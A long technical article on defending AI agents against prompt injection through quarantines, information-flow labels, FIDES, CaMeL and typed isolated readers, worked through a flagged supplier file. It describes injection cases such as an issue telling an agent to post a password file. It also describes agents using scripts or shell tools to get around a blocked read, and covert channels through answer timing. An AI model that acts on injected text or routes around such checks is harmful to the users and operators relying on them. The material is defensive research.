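| Incomplete deny list | 16 | The list lacks an entry for the file | Add the entry and test the list |
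| Following symbolic links | 15 | A harmless name points to the flagged file | Check the link's target |
| Change between check and use | 10 | The file changes after it passes | Check the file that the runtime actually opened |

A check can also come too late. The paper's examples are a permission check that runs after the action it should prevent, and a loader that runs an extension's set-up code before checking permission. The paper doesn't count late checks separately. A quarantine would have the equivalent fault if it added a file's text to the context, or to a summary, before looking up the flag.

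The researchers also wrote rules for two code scanners and tested them on 217 advisories they had not used to write the rules. The new rules raised one scanner's detection rate from 21.7 to 66.8 per cent and the other's from 13.8 to 75.1 per cent. These rates are generous because any warning in a file that the repair changed counted as a detection. The scanners produced thousands of warnings on OpenClaw's current code, and only 6 of the 50 that the researchers inspected matched the fault the rule described.

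Two of those six matter for a quarantine. In one, the code resolved symbolic links but ignored hard links, which give the same file a second name. In the other, the code checked whether a file was inside a folder by comparing only the start of its path as text, so a file in a neighbouring folder whose name started the same way could pass.

The scanners did worst on incomplete deny lists, finding 37.5 and 50 per cent of them. A scan can help find a read with no check, but it cannot show that every flagged source is on the list, because code with a missing entry looks the same as correct code.

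### When the file changes after the check

Suppose the runtime checks notes.md and finds no flag. Before the file tool opens it, another process replaces its contents with the text of the flagged file vendor.md. The check was correct when it ran, but the model still receives flagged text. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

The runtime can close this gap by opening the file before checking it and keeping it open, so that later changes to its name or links have no effect. It then reads the contents into memory once, checks their hash against the flag store, and gives the model those same bytes. Reading the file again for the model would leave the gap open.

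ActPlane's `block` decides as part of the operation, which Zheng and colleagues say leaves no such gap. This protects rules about paths, but if someone copies flagged text into a file whose path isn't flagged, the kernel will still allow the read, so the file tool also has to check the hash.

Similarly, a hook may approve a web address that then redirects the agent to the supplier's flagged page. The check has to cover every address in the redirect chain, which a proxy can do by checking each new connection.

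A scanner can also flag a file after a process has gained permission to read it. Unix systems normally check permission when a process opens a file, so a script that opened vendor.md at 09:59 could keep reading it after the scanner flagged it at 10:00. Claude Code applies changes to its sandbox's file lists from the next sandboxed command, so commands already running keep the old lists. When a runtime flags a file, it should stop any process that has the file open and discard any output from that process that hasn't yet reached the model.

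### What the refusal tells the model

An agent that fails to get a file's contents one way may try another. Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Zero Attack*, found that agents given a text notice in place of an image used a command-line tool to decode the image. The notice came from the researchers' own software and no rule forbade the read, so the agents were just persisting with their task. If the file tool blocks vendor.md, an agent might also try the shell, even without a hostile instruction.

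A useful explanation can discourage this. After ActPlane detected a violation, agents then complied in 31.4 per cent of cases when it returned only a generic denial, and in 97.7 per cent when it gave the reason and a way to comply. Many of the rules had an obvious next step, such as running the tests, so the effect may be smaller when an agent cannot have a file at all. A refusal for vendor.md should still offer an alternative, for example: "This source is blocked. Use the approved supplier list or ask the user."

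The refusal message must not quote the file, since even a short excerpt would make the refusal an exposed read. The runtime should build the message from fixed text and its own identifier for the source, and leave out the file's name, which an attacker may have chosen.

### vendor.md with a hook, then with a sandbox

Suppose first that the purchasing agent has only a hook, which checks file paths, hashes and recognisable shell commands. At 10:20 the model tries to read vendor.md, and the hook blocks it. The model then tries to print the file with a simple shell command, and the hook detects the filename and blocks that too. Next, the agent writes a script to collect delivery terms from every supplier file in the folder. The script's text doesn't mention vendor.md, so the hook allows it to run. The script opens vendor.md along with the other files and prints the attacker's text, which the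 runtime adds to the context.

Now suppose the operator adds an operating-system sandbox that covers shell commands and denies reads of vendor.md. The hook still allows the script, but the kernel blocks it from opening the file. Whether the script then stops with an error or continues with the other suppliers, the model doesn't receive the contents of vendor.md through that read. The operator also has to turn off retries outside the sandbox, or the agent could ask to run the same script without the restriction.

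The hook is still necessary because this sandbox does not cover the built-in file tool. Neither check stops a local tool server outside the sandbox from reading the file directly. Moving the runtime and its tool servers inside the boundary prevents those reads and also covers start-up files.

If the agent copied the page to supplier-notes.md at 09:55, the sandbox's rule for vendor.md does not apply to the copy. The hook can recognise an identical copy by its hash when the file tool requests it, but a script can still open the copy. To prevent this, the runtime could hash the files in the workspace when the scanner raises the flag and add the path of every match to the sandbox's list. Blocking reads of the 09:50 summary requires a filter in the memory system, and stopping a script from downloading the supplier's page again requires a proxy.

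A copy committed to Git is harder to handle. Denying access to Git's stored history would keep the old text from the model but break ordinary version-control commands. The runtime could instead offer a Git tool that runs outside the agent's sandbox and checks the contents of each old version before returning them.

Backups and virus scans still need to read vendor.md. If the boundary covers the whole runtime, a service outside the runtime can do these opaque reads. The agent should not be able to change that service or choose what it returns.

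## Tracking influence once flagged material has been read

A check on reads cannot undo a read that has already happened. The purchasing agent read the supplier's page at 09:40, twenty minutes before the scanner flagged it. A runtime may also deliberately let an agent with reduced powers read flagged material. In both cases the text is in the agent's context, and the runtime has to work out which later outputs that text may have influenced. Information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s, does this by attaching labels to data and updating them as a program runs.

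### Labels and the join rule

Dorothy Denning set out the standard model in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every piece of data belongs to a security class, and an ordering of the classes determines where data may flow. Data may flow from a public file into a secret one, but not the other way. When a program combines two inputs, the output takes the lowest class that is at least as restrictive as both, called their join. The ordering is a lattice if every two classes have a join and a greatest lower bound.

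With two integrity labels, joining trusted data with untrusted data gives untrusted data. Labels can also be sets. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a confidentiality label can list the people who may read a document, and joining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this to an assistant that answers email for a user named Alex. Only Alex and Priya may read a message from Priya that contains unpublished sales figures, and only Alex and Marco may read a message from Marco. Only Alex may therefore read a reply that draws on both, so the assistant cannot send it to Marco without asking.

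An integrity label can likewise list everyone who may have written the data, and the join then merges the lists. These lists help when a flag arrives late. If the runtime recorded only "trusted" for the supplier's page at 09:40, it has no way to find what the page has influenced when the flag arrives at 10:00. If every label lists its sources, the runtime can search for labels that include the page and relabel the data they are attached to, starting with the 09:50 summary.

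Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation worked out rules for integrity in the same decade. Under his strict policy, a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself. Under his low-water-mark policy, it may read anything, but its own level falls to the lowest level it has read, and it can no longer write to objects above that level. A quarantine that refuses reads resembles the strict policy, while Zha and Wang's contaminated context follows the low-water-mark policy. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program's level never rises, so a program that runs long enough may lose the permissions it needs to do its job.

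### Explicit and implicit flows

A few lines of ordinary code show two ways in which the supplier's page could influence an order:

```
page = read("vendor.md")       # untrusted
supplier = "Birch"             # trusted
note = page[:200]              # explicit flow
if "discount" in page:
    supplier = "Acme"          # implicit flow
order(supplier)
```

The variable `note` contains text copied from the page, which is an explicit flow. The variable `supplier` contains one of two values the programmer chose, but the page determines which one, so this is an implicit flow. A tracker that follows only copied values would label `supplier` as trusted.

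A stricter tracker could label everything the program assigns inside the `if` block. That still fails when the page does not mention a discount, because the program skips the block and the tracker has no assignment to label. Yet `supplier` is "Birch" only because the page did not mention a discount. To cover both outcomes, the tracker has to analyse the branch the program did not take.

An agent's choice of tool is the same kind of branch, but there is no code for a tracker to analyse. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes more generally that untrusted data can cause harm through its influence as well as its content.

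### Why the safe label covers the whole context

In the code above, an analyser can establish that `note` depends on the page and that today's date does not. A language model, however, draws on its whole context for every token, and there is no reliable way to tell which parts affected it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this a problem of granularity. Traditional systems can label single variables or memory locations, but it is unclear which parts of a model's context to label separately.

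The safe default is to give every output the join of the labels of everything in the context. Once vendor.md is there, every later output counts as tainted, whether it is an order, a summary or a remark unrelated to the file. This is crude, but it handles implicit flows within a session. A tool call is part of the model's output, so the choice of tool gets the same label as the text, and the runtime doesn't have to determine whether vendor.md influenced that choice.

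### How FIDES works

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, builds this default into the agent's loop. The runtime keeps one label for the conversation and joins it with the label of each new message. Anything the model outputs takes the conversation's label. Before a tool runs, a policy engine written in ordinary code checks the labels of the call and each of its arguments. The tool's result then takes the join of those labels and the labels of any stored data the tool read.

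The Microsoft researchers give two basic policies. A consequential action may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. A tool that sends data may run only if everyone who can read what arrives at the destination is allowed to read that data.

The first policy covers the call as well as its arguments, so it catches a hijacked choice of tool. The second covers only the arguments, which leaves a small leak. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the private data behind those choices. The researchers prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data but not implicit ones. They considered non-interference, a stronger property, too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects.

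FIDES can also keep the conversation's label from becoming stricter. If a tool returns data that would tighten the label, the runtime hides the data in a variable, as in Willison's design, and the model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. A policy can then require a trusted recipient for a message but allow an untrusted body, so a user can have a web page forwarded to a colleague without the page influencing who receives it. If the agent needs the variable's contents, it can query an isolated reader or reveal the text and accept the stricter label.

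### Sorting bug reports in Microsoft Agent Framework

In May 2026 Microsoft released an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports, called issues, for a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent can read issues, read and write files, and post public comments. An attacker submits an issue with a hidden instruction to read the project's password file and post its contents as a comment. In this example the developer has turned off the hiding of untrusted text, so the model reads the instruction.

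| Step | Label of the result | Label of the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to sort the issue | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | No tool call |
| `read_issue` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| `read_file` on the password file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| `post_comment` with the passwords | No result | Untrusted, private | Refused, because the tool accepts only public data |
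| `write_file`, if the attacker asks for that instead | No result | Unchanged | Refused, because the tool does not accept untrusted data |

The confidentiality label blocks the comment, and the integrity label blocks the change to a file. If the developer has enabled approvals, the system asks the user to approve each blocked action instead of refusing it outright.

If the hidden instruction had asked only for a misleading public comment, the published code would not have blocked it. The context would be untrusted but public, and the code sets no integrity limit on `post_comment`. The announcement describes the tool as unavailable while any untrusted content is in scope, but the code does not enforce this. A developer can add that limit, but the agent would then need someone's approval before commenting on any issue it had read.

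The announcement also describes the check in two ways. In one passage, the framework refuses `write_file` if the path or the text comes from an untrusted source, which implies that individual arguments carry labels. In another, it compares each call with the strictest combination of the labels on everything the model has read. Microsoft's documentation for the feature describes only the second method, and Microsoft elsewhere refers to a "global context label" in the framework, so the release seems to check the label of the whole context. Labels on individual arguments appear in a separate prototype for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

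Checking the context and checking the arguments give the same result when the model writes the arguments itself, since everything it writes takes the context's label. The results can differ when the runtime hides untrusted text in a variable, which is the framework's default. The context then stays trusted, so a check of the context alone would let the agent save the hidden text into a project file, while a check of the arguments would block it. A builder should test this case before relying on the default.

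Missing labels are another weakness. According to the announcement, an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. Microsoft's undated documentation gives a safer default of untrusted and public for such a tool's output, but according to another passage, the output takes the combined label of the tool's inputs. An unlabelled web tool could therefore return a hostile page as trusted under the announcement's default, or under the combined-label rule if the tool's inputs were trusted. Both defaults would also treat private records from an unlabelled tool as public. Developers should therefore label every tool on both scales.

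Even with correct labels, one untrusted read taints the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops the content. A purchasing agent that read one outside page at 09:00 could still be unable to place an order at 17:00.

### What conservative labels cost

The FIDES paper measures this drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. The tasks simulate office work, travel booking, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. The basic agent in the table tracks labels but cannot hide text in variables. All four rows use OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the percentages show the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

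| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field labeled as trusted. The zero counts therefore show that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often the labels would be right in practice.

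The checks blocked more than half of the basic agent's banking tasks and most of its Slack tasks, and hiding text in variables recovered some of them. The checks did not reduce the number of travel tasks the basic agent completed, because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context. FIDES did worse on travel because GPT-4o often mishandled variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks instead of 41. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose fewer tasks. No model can recover the tasks that the checks block by design, such as reading a file and making a payment requested in it.

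One banking task shows how an outsider can influence an agent even when the runtime enforces its policies correctly. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The runtime hid the transaction's subject line, which was labeled untrusted, but showed the model the amount and date. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password, and no policy blocked the change. The sender of a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger a password change without getting any text to the model.

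### Three ways to reduce over-tainting

Over-tainting, also called label creep or label explosion, occurs when labels spread to so much data that the runtime blocks legitimate work. Kim and colleagues group the remedies for agents into tracked variables, repeated execution, and models that inspect the flow.

Tracked variables, as in FIDES, preserve the guarantee because the main model never receives the hidden text. They help only if the agent can plan its calls without knowing what the text says. In 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks and about 43 per cent of its banking and Slack tasks, the next call depends on what the agent has read.

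Repeated execution runs the model again with some of the input removed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. If the purchasing agent had a trusted price list and the supplier's page in its context, and only the price list seemed to matter, the runtime would rerun the model without the page and could label the new answer as trusted.

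With this method, a wrong estimate cannot put the page's text into the new answer, because the page is absent when the model runs again. A poor estimate gives a poor answer rather than a false label. The page still has some influence, because the runtime chose what to keep by analysing a context that included it. Each repetition also requires another model call.

Attribution leaves the context unchanged and estimates how much a source influenced an output, using text similarity or another model's judgment. It needs no second run of the agent and can clear harmless outputs that the other methods would leave tainted, but if it underestimates the influence, it removes a label that should have stayed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses fuzzy labels that record how much information an output carries about each input. For integrity, even a small amount may be enough to do harm, because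 an account number is short and a decision whether to pay is a single bit.

### NeuroTaint, an auditor that runs afterwards

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which applies attribution to the log of a finished run. It cannot block an action, but it could help an operator judge whether the page that the agent read at 09:40 influenced an email at 09:55. NeuroTaint builds a graph that connects each source to later tool calls, including connections through memory. For each sensitive call, it then looks for evidence in this order:

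1. The call contains a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source's text when the agent read it.
2. The call and the source share enough characters in the same order, at least 15 per cent of the shorter text.
3. The two texts have similar meanings, according to a model that converts each into a list of numbers and compares them.
4. The call resembles one short passage of the source, which the comparison of whole documents can miss when a hostile paragraph sits in a long page.
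5. If none of these applies, a language model compares the agent's history with a version in which a neutral placeholder replaces the source, and judges whether the agent would still have made the call.

The last step is for implicit flows, in which flagged material influences an agent's action without being copied into its output. In one example, a fake policy email leads an agent to forward a customer's message that contains none of the email's text. The judge's answer is a prediction about the agent, and its confidence score is the judge's own estimate, not a measured probability.

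To test the system, Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half with a flow from a source to a sensitive call and half without. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. It found every flow whose detection depended on the marker, shared characters or a matching passage, 75 of the 85 that required a comparison of meaning, and 37 of the 40 that required the judge. Seven of the 13 misses involved text that had passed through several rounds of paraphrase. The audit added an average of a quarter of a second per run.

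The false-alarm figure may be too favourable. The researchers raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If these were the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the test gave NeuroTaint information that it would not have in real use.

Cai and colleagues' comparison with FIDES needs even more caution. They report that FIDES found only 108 of the flows, missed 92, and raised 106 false alarms. Forty of the misses came from four of the 20 frameworks, where their version of FIDES flagged nothing. They also count it as unable to detect hijacked tool choices, but the join rule makes every call after an untrusted read in the same session untrusted, whatever its arguments contain. The false alarms are more plausible, because a system that relies on labels alone cannot distinguish a report that repeats hostile material from one that merely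 came after it.

NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 93.5 to 54.7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. The researchers attribute the fall to stronger models stopping some attacks before the sensitive call, so part of the drop comes from attacks that left no flow to detect. NeuroTaint offers no guarantee, because every finding depends on a similarity threshold or a model's judgement.

### FlowSeal, labels with a model as the last check

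FlowSeal, the defence in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, uses attribution before an action instead of after it. It protects private records held by a personal assistant from outsiders who question the assistant, and it leaves prompt injection to other defences. Each record's label names its owner. Once the assistant reads a record, FlowSeal marks the context and intercepts every later outgoing message or shared edit. It lets content through to approved recipients and blocks it for banned ones. For everyone else, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked".

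One of the attacks in the study works entirely by implicit flow. An outsider gives the assistant a shared page of true and false statements about someone and asks it to delete the errors. The assistant writes nothing private, but the statements it leaves on the page are the true ones. Against a defence that relied on written instructions to check identity and consent, this attack revealed 75.6 per cent of the private items. FlowSeal reduced that to 2.3 per cent. For an attack that disguised the request as filling in a shared document, the rate fell from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent.

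FlowSeal's theorem states that nothing derived from a private record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly approves it. Ordinary code ensures that the checker runs, but everything after that depends on the checker's accuracy. The researchers tested how much work it does by replacing its answers with a fixed one, using the shared-document attack and a set of harmless tasks:

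| Checking model | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each output | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The middle row shows the result of using conservative labels that cannot be removed. Its zero is partly due to the set-up, in which every recipient was unknown and the data's owners ignored all requests for permission. FlowSeal was over-cautious even in trials where owners were willing to agree. It completed 32.7 per cent of the authorised disclosures in those trials, compared with 61 to 86 per cent for the other defences, mainly because the assistant asked for consent less often.

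*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a design in which ordinary code checks the labels, which contradicts the paper's criticism that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model. Of the two systems, only FlowSeal has a model make the final decision.

### Where labels go missing

Trackers that compare text miss paraphrases, and they have little or nothing to compare when flagged material hijacks the agent's choice of tool. Conservative labels handle both cases because they ignore wording, though they have the drawback measured above. The runtime must also carry the label wherever the text goes, and it can lose the label when it summarises a session, ends one, or passes work to another agent.

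Compaction of a long conversation is one such point. A summary is a model's output, so by the join rule it should take the strictest label of everything it condenses. If the runtime stores labels on individual messages, deletes those messages during compaction and recalculates the context's label from what is left, the summary has no label. The agent then regains its tools while a version of the attacker's instruction may still be in its context. FIDES avoids this by keeping a single running label for the conversation, as long as compaction doesn't reset that label.

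Microsoft mentions label decay on compaction as a possible future remedy for over-tainting. It would be safe only if nothing tainted had influenced the remaining text. Ordinary code could ensure this by keeping the developer's instructions, the user's own messages and whatever the model wrote before the first tainted read, and discarding everything else. A model's summary of a contaminated session cannot meet this condition, even if it looks harmless.

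Labels are also lost between sessions if the runtime holds them only in working memory. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an agent saves a document's contents to memory and uses them in a report three days later. The second session starts with an ordinary retrieval and has no record of the note's source. NeuroTaint stores the label with the note and restores it on retrieval, but it still found only 7 of the 10 flows on the memory system Mem0, its lowest rate on any framework.

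Agents and tool servers can pass labels only if both sides support them. The MCP prototype puts labels in a metadata field that older software ignores, so a label can disappear at the first program that doesn't recognise it. A label's value also depends on the sender's assumptions. GitHub's server, which can now supply such labels, marks material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. If the purchasing agent had committed vendor.md to a private repository, the server would label the supplier's text as trusted on a later read.

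A policy can also let taint through while working as intended. Microsoft's sample policy for a workplace chat tool allows a message from an untrusted context if everyone in the channel may read the content. This protects confidentiality, but one of the readers may be another agent. Zha and Wang treat sending a message as a high-risk action for this reason. If the runtime permits the message, the receiving agent needs the taint label along with the text.

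Labels that survive hand-offs between agents accumulate. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents sharing a task of 20 tool calls. Some calls introduce a sensitive label, and each agent permanently keeps every label it receives. The researchers used the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it as a proxy for lost usefulness.

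With five agents and four sensitive calls, that share was about 5 percentage points higher when every message went through a coordinator than when the agents that needed to communicate were linked directly. The coordinator picks up the label of everything it relays. A main agent that collects answers from sub-agents also picks up their labels, unless the runtime gives it references to the answers instead of the text.

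Adding agents reduced the spread of labels because each agent has its own context, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped in every layout. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their simulation ran no language model, so it suggests which designs spread labels faster but not how much work a real group of agents would lose.

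## Using quarantined material through an isolated reader

At 10:20 the purchasing agent may need only one fact from vendor.md, such as whether the supplier delivers on Saturdays. If the quarantine blocks every such request, the user has to look up the answer in the file, and a user who does this often will want to switch the quarantine off. An isolated reader, which has no tools, can instead read the file and return an answer in a restricted form. The main model never receives the file's text, so it can keep its tools.

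### A gap in the first design

In Willison's 2023 design, the controller stored the reader's free text in variables and passed on only answers it could verify, such as one of a fixed set of categories. He called the design "pretty bad", partly because it was complicated to build and one mistake could let hostile text reach the model with the tools.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced a system called CaMeL and described a gap in the design that he hadn't noticed. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes, but the reader has to find the address in them. An instruction hidden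 in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address instead, and the controller then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

### How CaMeL handles a request

Suppose the user says, "Email the supplier in vendor.md and order 40 boxes." In CaMeL, a planning model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
page = read_file("vendor.md")
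address = ask_reader("Which email address takes orders?", page)
send_email(to=address, body="Please send 40 boxes.")
```

The program then runs as follows:

1. The planner writes all three lines before anything opens vendor.md, so the file's text cannot add a step.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, reads the file into `page`. It tags the value with its source and with the people who may read it.
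3. The interpreter gives the page and the question to the reader, which has no tools. It stores the reply in `address` with the tags of `page`, because the reply came from the page.
4. Before it sends the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags on each argument. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop this call or ask the user to confirm the address.

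*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, explains that an injection reaching the reader can alter only the value of a variable. The policy in step 4 then limits what the program can do with that value. For a quarantine, the policy could let text from vendor.md appear on the user's screen but never let it supply a recipient or an account number.

Someone has to write and maintain these policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also warn that users who receive too many approval requests may start accepting them all.

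### What the benchmarks show

The CaMeL paper claims that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark that the FIDES researchers also used. Garby and colleagues report that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had altered. The CaMeL paper puts this case outside its threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text match wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

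Two later projects reran CaMeL's code. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran it on the whole benchmark, while Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks, using two models and testing with the policies on and off.

| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 36 of 96 | 0 of 588 |
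| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 66 of 96 | 5 of 622 |

Both projects support the claim about security, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than a user would want. *SecureClaw* compared CaMeL with its own defence, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks, and connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter that may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed. The attack counts for banking cover only the runs that finished. The banking figures come from only 16 tasks, each run three times per model, so they are imprecise. Even so, turning the policies on roughly halved the number of completed tasks.

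Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file read that no plan for the user's task would contain, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan could also serve the attacker, so fixing it in advance did not rule out the attack. Even with its policies off, CaMeL still resisted these 47 attacks in 279 of 282 runs.

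A fixed plan failed unexpectedly in two runs with the policies off. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a loop that would run whichever tool call the file named. The attacker could then choose the actions even though the program never changed.

Planning before seeing any tool output also lowers an agent's success rate. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on 112 professional tasks that several agents shared. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The planner has to write code to handle each tool's output in advance, so the researchers first had to add the output's format to every tool's description.

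In the same study, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so attack counts on this benchmark are now of little use for judging the strongest models. The researchers warn that the result may be specific to the benchmark's attacks and that adapted ones might still succeed.

### A reader with three possible answers

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader that returns much less. L3M is a runtime that Amazon researchers wrote in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In the paper's example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can submit. The agent calls a small program instead of reading the report itself. The program fetches the report and passes it to a fresh model with no project files and no network access.

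The program asks this reader one question, such as whether the report describes a feature that has stopped working. It accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and uses "unclear" if the reader gives any other reply, fails or times out. The program then passes that word to the agent and discards the reader. A hostile report can take over the reader, but the reader has nothing to misuse, so the report can change only which of the three words the agent receives.

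The number of possible answers limits the report's influence. A message that can take one of N values carries at most log2 N bits, so a call with three possible answers passes at most log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. A hundred calls allow 3^100 sequences of answers, about 5 × 10^47, so together they pass at most 158.5 bits, or just under 20 bytes. This limit holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers.

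A free-text summary of 1,000 bytes can carry up to 8,000 bits, about 50 times as much as the hundred answers together. Ordinary prose carries less, but an attacker who controls the reader can choose any bytes. The summary can also contain a sentence that the agent obeys, a risk that the bit count doesn't measure. The answers avoid this risk because they use only three words, which the builder chose in advance.

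An attacker can still use a series of small answers to pass the agent a useful value, such as a false account number. An eight-digit number has 10^8 possibilities, or 26.6 bits, so 17 three-way answers could convey it if each question split the remaining numbers into three roughly equal groups. An agent that asked about one digit at a time would need up to three answers per digit, or 24 in all. The runtime should therefore limit the number of questions about each flagged source and keep the count across sessions.

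Eisenach and colleagues add that the call's timing and failures must reveal nothing beyond the word. If the agent could also tell how long an answer took, in whole seconds from one to eight, there would be 24 distinguishable results, and each call could pass 4.58 bits. The program could prevent this by returning every answer after the same delay. Reporting failures as "unclear" removes the signal from failures, as long as no separate error message reaches the agent.

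### Ranking the return types

Three words are too few to answer many questions. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a reader return true or false, numbers, and choices from a fixed list, because none of these can contain a written command. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also allow dates. The table ranks these types from safest to riskiest by how much information vendor.md could pass in one answer.

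| Return type | Example for vendor.md | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the supplier deliver on Saturdays? | 2 | 1 bit |
| Fixed menu | Which of five delivery times applies? | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Number in a range | What is the price per box, from £1 to £100? | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Validated date | Which day next year is the first delivery? | 365 | 8.5 bits |
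| Free text | What are the terms, in up to 1,000 bytes? | 2^8000 | 8,000 bits |

The order of the middle rows depends on the limits the builder sets. A number without a maximum can be as risky as text, because a long enough number can encode a whole sentence. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent decoding attacks of this kind, and every number should have a minimum and maximum for the same reason. When the reply is a date, trusted code should parse it as a real calendar date and rewrite it in a standard format, so that no other text comes with it.

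A menu is safe only if the builder or the main model sets the choices before the reader opens the page. If the reader compiled a menu of product names from vendor.md, one of the "products" could be an instruction.

Agents can do a lot of ordinary work with typed answers. Nikolić and colleagues replaced the untrusted parts of web pages with labelled placeholders, and the agent could ask a reader typed questions about each one. On ten websites built for the test, three agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the defence, even when the tasks required the hidden content. The researchers assume the site owner is honest, so the rest of each page stays visible. In the case of vendor.md, the whole page is suspect, so the runtime would have to hide all of it.

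Some questions need a free-text answer. In a test on the code-hosting software GitLab, Nikolić and colleagues let the reader return text only after the agent had declared the task unsolvable and the user had approved the wording. With this option, the agents completed as many tasks as undefended agents did. Willison's controller instead showed the text to the user without passing it to the main model. This protects the model, but the text might still persuade the user to paste private data into a website. The runtime should at least label the text as coming from a blocked source.

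### A well-formed answer can be false

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the supplier. The reader returns eight digits from vendor.md, and trusted code confirms that they have the right format for an account number. The attacker's account number would also pass this check. A false payment line is enough for the attack, even if the page contains no instructions to the model, because a reader that did its task perfectly would still copy the false number.

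Restricted types don't protect against misleading data, as their designers acknowledge. Jacob and colleagues exclude it from the attacks they try to stop, and Eisenach and colleagues note that a "no" can fit the required type and still be wrong. The only two attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent used misleading data. The user had asked the agent to make a payment as directed in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues point out that several independent systems fail on similar cases, which suggests a limit of the whole approach.

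A policy can stop the payment by checking where the account number came from. If the number is still tagged as coming from vendor.md, the runtime can refuse to use it or compare it with an independent record, such as an account the company has paid before. Calling the supplier to confirm the account number also works, but only if the phone number comes from a source other than vendor.md. For a question about Saturday deliveries, the user may reasonably accept the risk of a false answer.

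### Tasks whose plan depends on the page

An agent cannot plan some tasks without knowing what the source contains. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes bugs from public reports. If the agent holds the report in a variable it cannot read, it has to guess which bug to fix, so their reader returns details such as the file, the line number and the type of bug.

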